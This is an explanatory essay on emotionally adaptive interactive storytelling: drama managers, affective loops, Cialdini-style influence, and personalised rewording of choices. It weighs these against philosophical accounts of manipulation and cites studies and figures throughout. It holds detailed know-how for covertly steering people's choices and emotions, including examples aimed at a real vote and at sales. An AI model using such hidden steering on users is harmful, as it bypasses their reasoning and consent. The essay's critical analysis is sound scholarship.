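# Emotionally adaptive storytelling systems and the boundary with manipulation

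## Drama managers, player models and what counts as manipulation

An interactive narrative is a story whose course depends partly on what the player does. The player may take part by reading, typing or moving a character. Some interactive narratives also respond to the player's feelings. Software estimates whether the player is bored, frightened or fond of a character, then changes what happens next to produce a feeling the author wants or make a particular decision more likely. Since the early 1990s, researchers have worked on software that steers stories for entertainment, teaching and military training. Some recent systems use large language models, which are trained on text and can write new scenes while the story runs.

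Much of this is ordinary craft, since a thriller writer also decides when the reader should be afraid. But the same software could be used to sell a product or sway a vote, and then the steering begins to look like manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning. Persuasion is broader and covers any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, so the same scene can count as manipulation on one account but not on another.

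### Steering a story

Suppose an author plans a short story for one player. The player arrives at a lighthouse on a stormy night to relieve Ines, the old keeper. A logbook in the cellar shows that the lamp was dark on the night a ship went down. If the player wins her trust, Ines confesses that she put it out. At dawn the player decides whether to report her.

The author could draw this as a branching story graph, in which points are plot events and arrows are the choices that lead from one to the next. *Interactive Narrative* (Riedl and Bulitko, 2013), a review of some twenty years of research, gives the Choose-Your-Own-Adventure novels as the classic example. Writing every path by hand protects the author's vision but soon becomes unmanageable. If each point offered two choices and no paths rejoined, ten choices in a row would require 1,024 endings.

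A drama manager is software that takes over that work from the author by monitoring the story and choosing what happens next to serve a set goal. Researchers also call it an experience manager, especially where the goal is teaching. Riedl, Bulitko and Thue (2011) trace the idea to a 1986 proposal by Laurel. The manager projects possible futures from the current point in the story, scores them by the author's criteria, and intervenes to bring about the best one it can reach, given that the player is free to act. For the lighthouse story, the author might specify that a good night includes the logbook and then the confession, and that Ines must not die before she has spoken.

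Many managers also use a player model, the system's estimate of a player's preferences, likely choices or feelings, based on behaviour, ratings or sensor data. The model might rate a player who tries every locked door and cuts conversations short as curious and impatient. The manager would then put the logbook behind a lock instead of having Ines mention it over supper.

Now the player takes the boat key and heads for the mainland before Ines has confessed. Riedl and Bulitko describe two responses. The manager can intervene by flooding the engine so that it will not start, or it can accommodate the move by rewriting the plot so that the player reaches the harbour and the harbourmaster turns out to be guilty. This conflict between the author's plan and the player's freedom is called the narrative paradox.

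Clerc, Sallak and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative*, give it a numerical form. They treat a story as a set of states joined by two kinds of transition, the player's actions and the system's events, and compute two rates from each session:

- acceptance rate = player proposals the manager accepts ÷ all player proposals
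- event rate = system events ÷ all transitions that take place

Suppose the player proposes five actions. The manager accepts four, blocks the attempt to start the boat by flooding the engine, and adds a knock at the door unprompted. The acceptance rate is 4/5. The flooded engine and the knock are events, so two of the six transitions are events and the event rate is 1/3.

Neither figure measures whether the choices mattered. If the manager had accommodated the boat trip, the acceptance rate would have risen to 1, but the player would still have met a confession. Any discussion of steering therefore needs to separate agency, the player's real power to change the story, from perceived agency, the power the player reports having. Designers have often aimed for perceived agency. In *Dynamic Experience Management in Virtual Worlds for Entertainment, Education, and Training*, Riedl, Stern and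 colleagues (2008) aimed to balance a coherent story against "perceived user self-agency", and described a manager that "manipulates a virtual world to coerce a participant's experience". The manipulation here is of the fictional world, and the verbs are engineers' shorthand. But Riedl and Bulitko add that the player should not be aware of the manager or its interventions. Philosophers who write about manipulation worry about something close to this combination of concealed control and a feeling of freedom.

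Players may feel the conflict between structure and agency less sharply than designers do. Fisher, Siler and Ware (2025), in *Structure, Agency, and Improvisation in Human-Led Digital Interactive Narrative Exercises*, paired students anonymously, one as an adventurer and the other as a game master with the powers of an experience manager. At intervals, both rated how well each action fitted the story and how free they felt to make meaningful choices. Across 30 rated sessions involving 25 students, the two ratings tended to rise and fall together. The group was small and the managers were human, so the result may not carry over to software. Still, it suggests that people can feel free under a well-run manager. That is good for entertainment, but it also means that players may not notice when something is steering them.

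### The affective loop

*The Ethics of AI in Games* (Melhart, Togelius and colleagues, 2023) divides the affective loop into a cycle of four stages: a system provokes an emotion, senses it, interprets it and adapts. The stages are easy to follow in the lighthouse cellar example.

1. Elicit: footsteps cross the floor above the player's head.
2. Sense: a wristband records the player's pulse, or the game logs how long the player stands still.
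3. Detect: a model turns those signals into an estimate, such as "fear, high and rising".
4. Adapt: the manager holds back the next noise, or brings it forward, and the cycle begins again.

The author can give the loop a target emotion curve, the sequence of feelings the player should have during the story, such as unease on arrival, terror in the cellar, pity at the confession and doubt at dawn. The drama manager then adjusts the story to bring the player's estimated emotions closer to that curve. Among released games, *Façade* (2005) responds to the meaning and emotional tone of what the player types, while *Nevermind* (2016), a horror game, adds dangers as the player's stress increases.

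Each stage raises its own ethical problems. Elicitation can become what designers call a dark pattern, a trick that exploits emotion to compel behaviour, often spending. Sensing reduces the player's privacy. Detection is opaque because the system infers an emotion that nobody has observed, and the player seldom sees the inference. After adaptation, it can be unclear who owns the resulting data and who is responsible for what the system produced.

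In *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, Farina explains why the affective loop matters for decisions as well as moods. Emotion plays a part in deliberation, so a system that can induce emotions can interfere with deliberation, which is part of what makes a choice the person's own. Farina also observes that a would-be manipulator gains from reading someone's emotions before and after an attempt, since the second reading shows whether it worked. The loop routinely takes both readings. Farina is concerned with future systems that read emotions accurately, which present ones struggle to do outside the laboratory. But Melhart and colleagues note that an adaptive system can often get strong effects even from a profile that is partly wrong.

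### Three accounts and two scenes

Two scenes will serve as tests. In the first, set in a cellar, the drama manager waits for the player's pulse to settle and then sends something heavy down the stairs, because the player model predicts that the fright will be greatest then. In the second, set in a kitchen, the software has learned that the player's district will soon vote on closing its coastguard station, and it counts a changed vote as success. When the player model estimates that the player's affection for Ines, a character, is at its peak, she describes what such a closure did to people she loved.

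*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Manipulators intentionally and covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities. An influence is hidden if people are unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was influencing them. Rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which removes acceptable alternatives, are both open forms of influence.

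On this account the kitchen scene is manipulation, provided nobody has told the player about the targeting. It would not be if a start screen announced that a campaign paid for the game and that the game would choose its timing. The cellar is harder to classify. The timing is hidden, but feeling a jolt of fear is not the same as making a decision. However, if the fright sends the player running upstairs to Ines, as the plot requires, then the manager has covertly steered a decision, and a literal reading would put a jump scare in the same class as the vote.

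Many people will think that open influence can still be manipulation. Klenk gives examples in *(Online) Manipulation*. A father tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. A worker openly tempts a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic to drink, in order to beat her to a promotion. Susser and colleagues reply that such people are usually trying and failing to hide their strategy, and that people who know about an influence can take it into account when they decide. This reply fits some guilt trips but not the second example, where the worker makes no secret of the aim. Knowing about an influence also does not always weaken it.

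Robert Noggle's 1996 account drops the requirement that manipulation be secret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), he holds that beliefs, desires and emotions have norms, and that to manipulate someone is to try to make theirs fall short of those norms. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, by dwelling on something that matters little to the choice at hand.

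The cellar scene counts as innocent, which seems right. Fear suits a dark cellar with something on the stairs, and the player doesn't falsely believe they are in danger at home. Whether the kitchen scene is manipulative depends on the details. If Ines exaggerates the effects of a closure, she plants a false belief. If she tells the truth, the scene may still distort the player's attention, with sorrow for an invented woman crowding out the costs and the alternatives. But a sincere campaigner might think voters ought to feel that sorrow. Philosophers disagree about whether the standard is the influencer's own or an objective one, and by the influencer's own standard the campaigner has done nothing manipulative. That standard is awkward to apply to software, because a drama manager has no view about which emotions are fitting, and if a language model composed the speech, the designer may never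 have read it.

Klenk defines manipulation by what explains the choice of method. His earlier work called it careless influence, a view that *(Online) Manipulation* defends and for which *Digital Well-Being and Online Manipulation* uses the wording "directed but careless". *Rethinking Manipulation*, a later essay, drops "careless" because it suggested laziness, while manipulators are often painstaking. Klenk now speaks of indifference, meaning that the manipulator chooses a method for something other than its ability to reveal reasons to the target. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* requires only that the influence be non-accidental, even if nobody intends it, and what a system optimises for can explain why the influence is not an accident.

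The indifference view is easy to apply to a drama manager because somebody has written down the manager's goal. If the manager chose Ines's speech because similar speeches had shifted similar players, the kitchen scene is manipulation, even if every word is true and everything is disclosed on the start screen. But the manager chose the noise on the stairs in the same way, and the noise frightens the player without revealing a reason for anything. Taken literally, the view makes the cellar scene manipulation too, unless the player's own wish to be frightened somehow counts in the scene's favour.

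All three accounts describe manipulation as a kind of influence, and an attempt to manipulate can fail. Studies of chatbots therefore distinguish a model's propensity (how often it uses manipulative techniques) from its efficacy (how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after talking with it). Ethicists similarly distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome, and legal definitions tend to add further conditions.

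### Fiction and consent

All fiction moves people by means other than argument. A novelist may have a child die to make readers weep, and readers hope to become absorbed in the story, a state psychologists call narrative transportation and measure by questionnaire. This is a problem for defining manipulation as any influence besides rational persuasion and coercion, because every novel would then manipulate its readers. If manipulation were also always wrong, every novel would wrong them.

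The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same problem with milder examples. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking may teach the viewer nothing new, and dressing up for an interview gives the employer little information about how the candidate usually looks, yet neither seems manipulative. One could define "reason" broadly enough to include appeals to emotion, but that would leave the original question of which appeals to emotion are manipulative.

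A better reply is that the audience has agreed to be moved. *Ethics of Interactive Storytelling* (Hyrynsalmi, Kimppa and Smed, 2022) applies contract theories of ethics, treating a player who enters a storyworld as implicitly accepting an agreement with its designer. The agreement can cover devices the player never learns about, much as people who buy tickets to a magic show consent to being fooled without knowing how. The player came for the scare in the cellar, and a drama manager doesn't break the agreement merely by being hidden.

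The agreement has limits, though. Someone who opens the lighthouse story accepts fear in the cellar and sorrow for Ines, but that agreement doesn't cover the coastguard vote. Some stories are meant to have effects outside the story. Riedl and colleagues built a second system to give military trainees practice in leadership and cultural awareness, and the exercise would be pointless if the trainees took nothing away from it. Trainees know that, and readers of a political novel generally know that its author has a cause. The deciding factor seems to be whether the player agreed to the lasting effect.

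A player who agrees to be frightened has not necessarily agreed to be measured. A novelist cannot see readers' pulses and writes one text for everybody, so critics can read the same pages as the public and object to them. An adaptive story may exist in a version that only one person ever sees, made from data that person did not know the game was collecting. *The Walking Dead*, a 2012 game, already computed a morality profile of the player after each level. Hyrynsalmi and colleagues warn that such profiles could reveal much about a player's personality and serve the platform's owner at the player's expense. They raise a similar worry about characters who promote real products, because players may not be able to tell the promotion from the fiction. Even if the promotion is defended as a way to pay for the story, they argue, it would have to be visible.

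Hyrynsalmi and colleagues suggest asking whether the contract treats its weakest party, the player, fairly. A player who finds the storyworld unfair can leave. That remedy works for a dull or cruel story, but it works badly when the player cannot detect the unfairness or the designer has built the story to be hard to leave.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the fact that some influence is unavoidable does not make all deliberate influence acceptable. Its example concerns "nudges", small changes to how people encounter a choice. Passengers on a crowded subway train are bound to jostle one another, but that does not entitle a man to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The same reply applies to a defender of adaptive stories, who might argue that arranging a story deliberately adds no wrong because every story has to be arranged somehow.

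Real systems fall at many points between the cellar and the kitchen, and they differ on these questions:

- What does the system maximise: fright, enjoyment, time spent in the story, a purchase, a change of opinion?
- What does it know about the player, and did the player knowingly supply it?
- What does it change: the order of events, the wording of a choice, a character's behaviour, the facts as the player understands them?
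- What has anyone told the player, about the steering and about its purpose?
- Does the effect outlast the story, and did the player want it to?
- Whose interest does the steering serve, and would the player, on learning of it, still call it part of the entertainment?

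## Search-based drama management and the use of social influence on players

In 1992 Joseph Bates proposed building drama managers that work like chess programs. After each move by the player, the software projects possible futures and chooses its reply to reach the best one, but its goal is to give the player a good story instead of beating them. Peter Weyhrauch developed the idea in a 1997 dissertation and reported excellent results on a small detective story. *Search-Based Drama Management in the Interactive Fiction Anchorhead* (Nelson and Mateas, 2005) tested it on a larger story, where it did much less well.

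### Managing Anchorhead

*Anchorhead* is a text game by Michael Gentry in the style of H. P. Lovecraft. The player's husband has inherited a mansion from relatives he never knew, and the last occupant murdered his own family there. Nelson and Mateas edited the second day of the story to stand alone, with two endings. In one, the player finds a puzzle box in a safe, takes a lens from the box, fits it to a telescope and sees an evil god approaching on a comet. In the other, the player gets a vagrant talking with liquor, trades a protective amulet for the vagrant's sewer key and finds a book in the sewers that explains the family's history.

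The author first breaks the story into plot points, which are the events the drama manager needs to track, and records which must come before others. For instance, the player must find the safe and learn its combination before opening it. These constraints rule out only what is physically impossible in the game, so they still allow many bad stories.

Next the author decides what the manager can do:

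- A causer makes a plot point happen. The vagrant starts talking about his past without being asked.
- A denier makes a plot point impossible, either for good or until a paired action restores it. If the player hasn't found the safe yet, the bookcase hiding it can turn into an ordinary bookcase.
- A hint makes a plot point more likely. The vagrant mentions that the crypt key is in the basement.
- An ending stops the game.

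Finally, the author writes an evaluation function, which scores a complete story as a weighted sum of features, each rated from 0 to 1. Nelson and Mateas used seven features, five of which describe the story: whether events cluster in one place, whether successive events concern the same thing, whether earlier events motivate later ones, whether the opening mixes the subplots, and whether the later part settles on one. The other two rate the manager's interventions. "Choices" measures how many plot points could have come next at each moment, and "manipulativity" penalises actions that the player would probably notice and find suspicious.

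This use of the word is odd because Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. A manager scores well on this feature by keeping its influence hidden, so by their definition a better score means more manipulation.

To see how the scoring works, suppose the player has just found the safe and only two plot points can come next. Learning the combination leads to a coherent story, which scores 0.9 on the five story features combined. Going to see the vagrant leads to a muddled story, which scores 0.3. Without intervention, the player is equally likely to do either, and a hint makes the hinted event twice as likely as the other. The choices feature scores 1 if both events remain possible and 0 if only one does. If we ignore manipulativity, the story features carry 85% of the weight and the choices feature carries 15%.

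| Manager's action | Chance of the combination next | Expected story score | Choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1/2 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.660 |
| Hint at the combination | 2/3 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.745 |
| Cause the discovery | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.765 |

The manager therefore causes the discovery. A full search repeats this calculation at every later step, using the rule

V(h) = max over a of Σ P(p | h, a) × V(h, a, p)

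where h is the story so far, a is an action the manager could take, and the sum runs over every plot point p that might follow. At the end of the story, V is the author's score. The manager assumes that it will choose the best action each time and that the player will behave as the player model predicts.

The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the length of the story, so Weyhrauch's method looked a little way ahead, then sampled random completions and averaged their scores. In his detective story, *Tea for Three*, the average managed story scored at the 97th percentile of unmanaged ones. In *Anchorhead*, the same method reached only the 64th. When Nelson and Mateas gave the manager actions to cause, deny and restore every plot point, it did worse than no manager. The random completions included no further actions by the manager, so the method handled badly any action that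 depended on a later one, such as blocking an event now and restoring it afterwards.

All the players were simulated. They picked plot points at random except when they followed hints, and the author's own function scored the results. Nelson and Mateas acknowledged that someone would still have to check whether higher scores meant better games.

### Variety without choice

In 2006 Nelson, Roberts and others replaced the live search with reinforcement learning, in which the program learns a policy by trial and error before anyone plays. The policy scored well with the full set of causers and deniers. But a manager that can reliably produce the best story may produce the same one every time.

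Roberts, Nelson and colleagues (2006) proposed a different goal in *Targeting specific distributions of trajectories in MDPs*. The game's author specifies how often each story should occur, and the drama manager acts to match those frequencies as closely as possible. Roberts and colleagues called the method a targeted trajectory distribution Markov decision process, or TTD-MDP. A Markov decision process is a standard model of sequential decisions under uncertainty, and a trajectory here is a whole story from first plot point to last. The solution is a policy that assigns probabilities to the manager's possible actions after each partial story.

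Suppose the author wants half of games to end at the telescope, but 80% of players would end there if left alone. The manager can damage the telescope, which rules that ending out. If it does so with probability q, the telescope ending occurs in 0.8 × (1 − q) of games. Setting that equal to 0.5 gives q = 0.375, so the manager should damage the telescope in three out of eight games.

An author can derive the target distribution over stories from an evaluation function, so that bad stories never occur and good ones occur in proportion to their quality. *Authorial Idioms for Target Distributions in TTD-MDPs* (Roberts, Bhat and colleagues, 2007) describes an easier method, in which the author supplies a few model stories and the system aims for variations on them.

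Nelson and Mateas (2008), in *Another Look at Search-Based Drama Management*, objected that a TTD-MDP produces variety without giving the player any more choice. In the telescope example, three players in eight lose an ending because of a random draw, whatever they do. Agency requires that players can get a meaningfully different story by acting differently. Giving different stories to players who act identically, as a TTD-MDP can, does not provide this and may even make it harder for players to work out what their actions do.

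Their simulations supported the objection. In stories 16 plot points long, the TTD-MDP manager and a manager that only maximised the score each intervened about 15 times on average. Nelson and Mateas blamed the evaluation function for undervaluing choice. When they raised the weight on choices from 15% to 50%, both managers dropped to about five interventions. The same change reverses the result in the safe example, where doing nothing now scores 0.80, the hint 0.85 and the causer 0.45.

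They still saw a use for TTD-MDPs where the goal does come from outside the experience. *Autonomous Nondeterministic Tour Guides* (Cantino, Roberts and Isbell, 2007) applied the method to museum visits, where sending every visitor to the most famous work would spoil it for all of them.

These simulations gave the manager a causer and a denier for everything, but no hints, which Nelson and Mateas admitted was unlike a real game. The figure of 15 interventions therefore reflects a deliberately extreme toolkit. In *Computational Influence for Training and Entertainment* (2008), Roberts called the toolkit's causers "highly manipulative to the player".

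The proposed fix is incomplete because the choices feature counts the plot points that remain possible, regardless of how likely the player is to reach them. In the safe example, a hint strong enough to make the combination 100 times as likely as the alternative would lead about 99% of players to it, and the choices score would still be 1. Requiring a drama manager to maximise this feature therefore favours persuading players over blocking them.

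### What human players noticed

By then another group at Georgia Tech had put a manager in front of people. Sharma, Ontañón and colleagues, in *Drama Management and Player Modeling for Interactive Fiction Games*, reimplemented part of *Anchorhead* with a manager called C-DraGer, short for Case-based Drama manaGer. It keeps records of earlier players, each pairing what someone did with how much they liked each plot point. For a new player, it finds the records of people who played similarly and averages their ratings to predict what this player will enjoy. It then rates each possible future as

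interest = c × p + (1 − c) × a

where p is the predicted enjoyment, a is the score under the author's rules and c is the system's confidence in its player model. With c = 0.6, p = 0.8 and a = 0.5, the result is 0.68. The less sure the system is about the player, the more it relies on the author. C-DraGer had 28 actions to choose from, including doing nothing, and looked five moves ahead.

Twenty-two people played the game twice, once with the drama manager and once without, and learned which was which only afterwards. Half played the managed version first. Sharma and colleagues observed and interviewed them, and concluded that the manager improved the experience, especially for the nine participants with little or no gaming background. One participant, lost in the unmanaged version, asked if he could quit. Experienced players were less enthusiastic, and one found the hints too obvious.

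This evidence is encouraging but weak. The interviewers had built the system, and before asking players about the games, they told them which one had been managed. The player model also predicted players' ratings poorly. Of four groups of features drawn from people's play, only the record of the manager's actions correlated noticeably with the ratings, at 0.26; the other three were all within 0.08 of zero. The benefit probably came more from giving hints to players who were lost than from knowing the individual player.

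Two players' reactions bear on manipulation. Player 21 had reached one ending in his first game, and in his second the manager blocked the action that led there. The block was so obvious that he felt manipulated, and he said he would have preferred a hint towards the other ending. He said he would play such games again "if there are no deniers." Player 18 played the managed game first and thought some of the manager's hints were part of the game itself. He realised how much they had helped only when he played without them. Sharma and colleagues count this as positive feedback because it meant the manager was not intrusive.

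The player who complained of manipulation was the one who could see what the drama manager was doing. Designers who go by complaints will learn to replace visible barriers with influence that players don't notice. That isn't necessarily sinister, because clumsy barriers spoil a story, but a lack of complaints is poor evidence that players have no reason to object.

### Making players want what the author wants

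In *Learning to Influence Emotional Responses for Interactive Storytelling*, Roberts, Narayanan and Isbell (2009) took the 2008 criticism seriously and thought it probably applied to many other drama managers. Their approach was to leave the player's options unchanged and influence the player's goals instead. Roberts and Isbell had first set out this approach with three colleagues the year before.

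For the means they turned to six principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini had popularised, and which, as they noted, marketers often use to sell things. Suppose the author wants the player to buy the amulet in *Anchorhead* and give it to the vagrant. Any of the six might help:

- Reciprocation, the feeling that a favour deserves a return: the vagrant warns the player of some danger, then asks for the amulet.
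- Consistency, the wish to act in line with what one has already said or done: early on, he gets the player to promise to help him.
- Social proof, the habit of copying people like oneself: another newcomer to the town mentions having bought one.
- Liking: the vagrant is funny and kind, and his request is harder to refuse.
- Authority: a doctor says the old man needs protection.
- Scarcity: the shopkeeper has one amulet left.

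Each of these forms of influence makes compliance more likely, but the player can always refuse. Roberts and colleagues therefore conclude that "the affordance for self-agency is strictly preserved". They also say that the drama manager can bring the player's goals into line with the author's "without them realizing it is doing so". They expect a player who complies to attribute her actions to her own choices or to natural forces "rather than the influence of an exploiter".

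The approach was also meant to save work. The author would name an abstract goal, and the software would pick a principle and turn it into a scene. The six principles describe people in general. Yu and Riedl's drama manager later fitted the wording of options to individual players.

To test these ideas, the researchers built a website that told a story through text, YouTube clips and multiple-choice questions. The story's author aimed for a series of emotional changes in the player, so the system had to estimate what each clip made the player feel. It averaged the emotion the player named with the emotion implied by the player's next action. If the author had decided that "punch Thomas" means 70% anger and 30% fear, a player who reports anger and then punches Thomas scores (1 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.85 for anger and 0.15 for fear. The drama manager could compare these scores with the average viewer's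 to identify where the player reacts unusually and which clips were likely to produce the intended emotion. The paper describes a series of experiments that start with a fixed story to collect baseline data, then add influence techniques to see whether people's choices change. It reports no results from these experiments.

*Using Influence and Persuasion to Shape Player Experiences*, by Roberts, Furst and colleagues, presented a pilot study the same year, which indicated that social influence could guide decisions in an online choose-your-own-adventure story. A pilot study can justify a larger one, but it is weak evidence of how strong or reliable an effect is. Roberts's dissertation, *Computational techniques for reasoning about and shaping player experiences in interactive narratives* (2010), added experiments with human subjects and claimed that the techniques made players more engaged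 without their perceiving any loss of agency. It describes players as "often unknowing" participants in creating the experience. Figueiredo and Paiva, at a different laboratory, hypothesized in *Affecting Choices in Interactive Storytelling* (2010) that research on persuasion could be used to influence players in predictable ways.

A model that accurately predicts players' choices may not be enough to steer them. The creator of *Prisoners Dilemma (Twine Stories)*, a set of five short interactive stories made for an experiment, predicted people's final choice from features of the events in their earlier choices. The creator then sent people down paths that should have led them to choose a particular ending, but they didn't choose it. Adding unrelated choices, in case the lack of interactivity was the problem, didn't work either, and the creator re-engineered the story for a third attempt.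 This technique relied on earlier plot events rather than Cialdini's principles, so the failures don't refute Roberts.

Systems built on language models address the same problem with more fluent characters. *From Role-Play to Drama-Interaction* (2024) has the model guide players through a pre-written plot by dividing each goal into small steps. For example, to get the player to explore a reading room, one character looks for books, while another wants to do homework at the table and then discovers a box underneath it. *Towards Enhanced Immersion and Agency for LLM-based Interactive Drama* (2025) goes further and adapts the plot, analysing memories related to the player to guide how the characters behave. Neither method needs a rule about liking or reciprocation, but a friendly companion who asks the player to come and look at something could easily draw on both.

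### Is agency "strictly preserved"?

Social influence does leave players with every option, as a skilled salesman does with a customer, but the number of options is only part of a player's power to change the story. If 100 players would split evenly at a fork, and the manager's influence sends 95 down the author's branch, then 45 more players end up in the author's preferred story, though none has lost an option. Weak influence gives the author little control, while strong influence gives nearly everyone the same story, which was the original complaint about drama managers.

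The argument also shifts between agency and the perception of agency. Players keep their options because the principles only change the probability of each choice, and they still feel in control because they don't notice the influence. That feeling is not evidence that they have agency. Questionnaires on perceived agency are therefore a weak test of the technique, since a successful manager would change what players did without changing their ratings. A better experiment would warn half the players that the characters use sales techniques, compare their choices with those of the other half, and then tell the other half and ask whether they minded.

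Forcing events on a player resembles coercion as Susser and colleagues define it. The new method, offered in reply to Nelson and Mateas, gives the player back a choice. But it is very nearly manipulation on the same account, because it hides the influence and depends on what Roberts and colleagues call "triggers that cause humans to behave in a predictable manner".

The defence from consent applies here too, since players come partly for time pressure and charming liars. The influence may also give the player a good reason to act within the fiction. If the shopkeeper has only one amulet left, the player is right to hurry, and the drama manager can make that true by removing the others from the shop. The only consequence is that the player goes to the sewers, so these defences seem sufficient for a game like *Anchorhead*.

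*Beyond Adversarial* (Roberts, Riedl and Isbell, 2009) suggests a poker program that chooses which cards to deal so that the game includes bluffs and lucky draws. The program aims to entertain the player rather than win, but the paper adds that it "must not get caught cheating", because too many coincidences would break the player's belief in the game. People playing *Anchorhead* expect an author to have arranged events, whereas poker players expect chance and might well feel cheated by a great hand that the software had chosen for them.

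The method also doesn't restrict the author's goals to the fiction. Software that can turn "get the player to buy the amulet" into a scene could do the same with "get the player to buy the sequel". The shopkeeper's claim that only one amulet is left would then become a claim about real stock, which the drama manager cannot make true by editing the game's shop. The player would also be spending real money.

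## Rewording choices to steer players: Yu and Riedl's drama manager

Roberts and colleagues relied on principles of influence that work on people in general. Hong Yu and Mark Riedl, also at Georgia Tech, built a drama manager that learns which appeals work on a particular player. In *Data-Driven Personalized Drama Management* (2013), they tested it on two stories from the Choose-Your-Own-Adventure series, *The Lost Jewels of Nabooti* and *The Abominable Snowman*. At each fork, the player picks from a list of options. The manager decides how each option is described but never removes one from the list.

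### Several wordings for one branch

Early in *The Abominable Snowman*, the player plans to look for the Yeti with a friend, Carlos, who has gone ahead to the Everest base camp and lost radio contact. Mr Runal, a Nepalese official, warns against the search and offers a trip to photograph tigers instead. *Personalized Interactive Narratives via Sequential Recommendation of Plot Points*, a 2014 article by Yu and Riedl, lists the seven options they wrote for this choice. Three lead to the Yeti: Carlos could be in danger, the player could be the first person to photograph a Yeti, and the player has spent a long time preparing. Four lead to the tigers: it is wise to play safe, tiger photographs could earn a fortune, friends have recommended the region, and Mr Runal is an expert. Each option appeals to a different motive, and several follow Cialdini's principles of persuasion.

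The player never sees all seven. At each fork the manager works through four steps:

1. It chooses the plot point that should come next.
2. It predicts how this player would rate every available option, from 1 to 5.
3. It shows the option with the highest predicted rating for the wanted branch, and the option with the lowest predicted rating for each other branch.
4. The player rates the options on the screen and picks one, and the manager adds the ratings to its data.

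The 2013 paper illustrates this with a fork between plot points 10 and 11. Options k1, k2 and k3 lead to plot point 10, while j1, j2 and j3 lead to plot point 11, which is where the manager wants the player to go. It predicts that the player likes the options in this order:

k1 > j1 > k2 > j2 > k3 > j3

If the manager showed the best option for each branch, the player would pick k1 and go to plot point 10. It therefore shows j1 and k3, which still offers plot point 10 but in the wording that appeals least to this player. Of the nine possible pairs of one k and one j, the player would choose the j in only three. If the predictions are right, selecting the pair instead of leaving it to chance raises the probability that the player chooses the j from one in three to near certainty.

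This works only on players whose choices depend on the wording. If a player wanted to reach plot point 10 however the options were worded, and so ranked every k above every j, no pair would send them to plot point 11.

### Predicting what a player will like

Yu and Riedl predicted the ratings with collaborative filtering, a method that recommender systems use for films, books and music. It estimates one person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. The data form a matrix with a row for each option and a column for each player. Most cells are empty because nobody reads every option, and the algorithm fills them with predicted ratings.

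The version that predicted best in the 2013 study, non-negative matrix factorisation, treats each player as a mixture of a few hidden types. It looks for types and mixtures that reproduce the known ratings as closely as possible:

R ≈ W × H

Here R is the matrix of ratings, W contains each type's rating of every option, and H contains how much of each type is in each player. Suppose one type rates the Carlos option 5 and the tiger fortune 1, and another type does the reverse. If a new player's ratings so far look three-quarters like the first type and one-quarter like the second, the predicted rating is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4 for Carlos and 2 for the fortune. To send this player after the Yeti, the manager mentions Carlos and presents the tigers as a way to get rich.

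Earlier personalised drama managers such as PaSSAGE sorted players into types that a designer had defined. Collaborative filtering finds the types automatically, though Yu and Riedl admit that they are hard to interpret. A designer might therefore be unable to tell a player why she got one wording and not another.

Yu and Riedl trained the model on data from 121 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read six stories, which gave 726 playthroughs and ratings for 214 options. During this stage, the software picked one wording per branch at random. When trained on 80% of the players, the best model correctly predicted about 81% of the others' choices. Accuracy was almost as high, at 80%, when the model had their ratings only from the other book, so preferences learned from one story carried over to another.

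Some of those choices were easy to predict. At the Yeti fork, 84% of the training players carried on with the hunt, so always guessing "Yeti" would have been right that often. Yu and Riedl don't report how accurate it would have been to guess the most common option at every choice.

### What the 2013 test measured

To test the manager, Yu and Riedl recruited 72 new people. Each read five stories from *The Lost Jewels of Nabooti* without steering, so that the manager could learn their tastes, and then one from *The Abominable Snowman* with steering. The manager always steered 43 players toward the leftmost branch in the story diagram and the other 29 toward the rightmost. Players steered left took the leftmost branch 74.07% of the time, compared with 53.91% without steering. Those steered right took the rightmost branch 70.83% of the time, compared with 44.52% without steering.

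A branch's position on the left or right of a diagram doesn't make it better for players, so the test could show that the drama manager steered them but not that they benefited. Yu and Riedl also assigned scores to the stories, giving the highest to those with endings on the target side. The average score of players' stories rose from 3.21 to 4.0 with the leftmost target and from 2.77 to 4.03 with the rightmost, but these increases reflect the same steering and don't measure enjoyment.

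It is also unclear how much of the steering came from the wording. In the k and j example each branch gets one option, but in the test the manager showed two options for the wanted branch and one for each of the others. At a fork with two branches, a player clicking at random would take the wanted one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% without steering, when each branch had one option. The 67% figure would be lower at forks with three branches, and at the last forks, which kept only their original wordings.

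People don't click at random, and a rough way to allow for their preferences is to suppose that a second option doubles the odds of choosing a branch. The unsteered 53.91% would then become about 70%, and the 44.52% about 62%. By that estimate, choosing the wording well added four percentage points on the left and nine on the right. But a second option may not sway someone who cares where a branch leads, so the wording may have had a larger effect.

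The unsteered figures are an imperfect baseline because they come from the training players, whom Yu and Riedl had asked to explore as much as possible over several readings, rather than from a randomly assigned control group. All players also had to rate the options before choosing, so they probably paid more attention to the wording than players of an ordinary game would. A cleaner test would give a control group two randomly chosen wordings for the wanted branch and one for each other branch.

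The 2014 article reports a smaller test at the Yeti fork, with 27 players and again two of the three options leading to the target. The share who chose the Yeti rose from 72.2% to 95% when the manager steered players toward it, and the share who chose the tigers rose from 27.8% to 66% when the tigers were the target. Random clicking would also have produced about 66%, but the second result is more impressive than that suggests because most people at this fork wanted the Yeti.

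### Steering towards enjoyment

Yu and Riedl steer players because players choose without knowing what comes next. A player may pick the option that sounds most exciting and end up with a story they like less than the one they turned down. If software can predict which story they would enjoy, it can steer them to it for their own sake.

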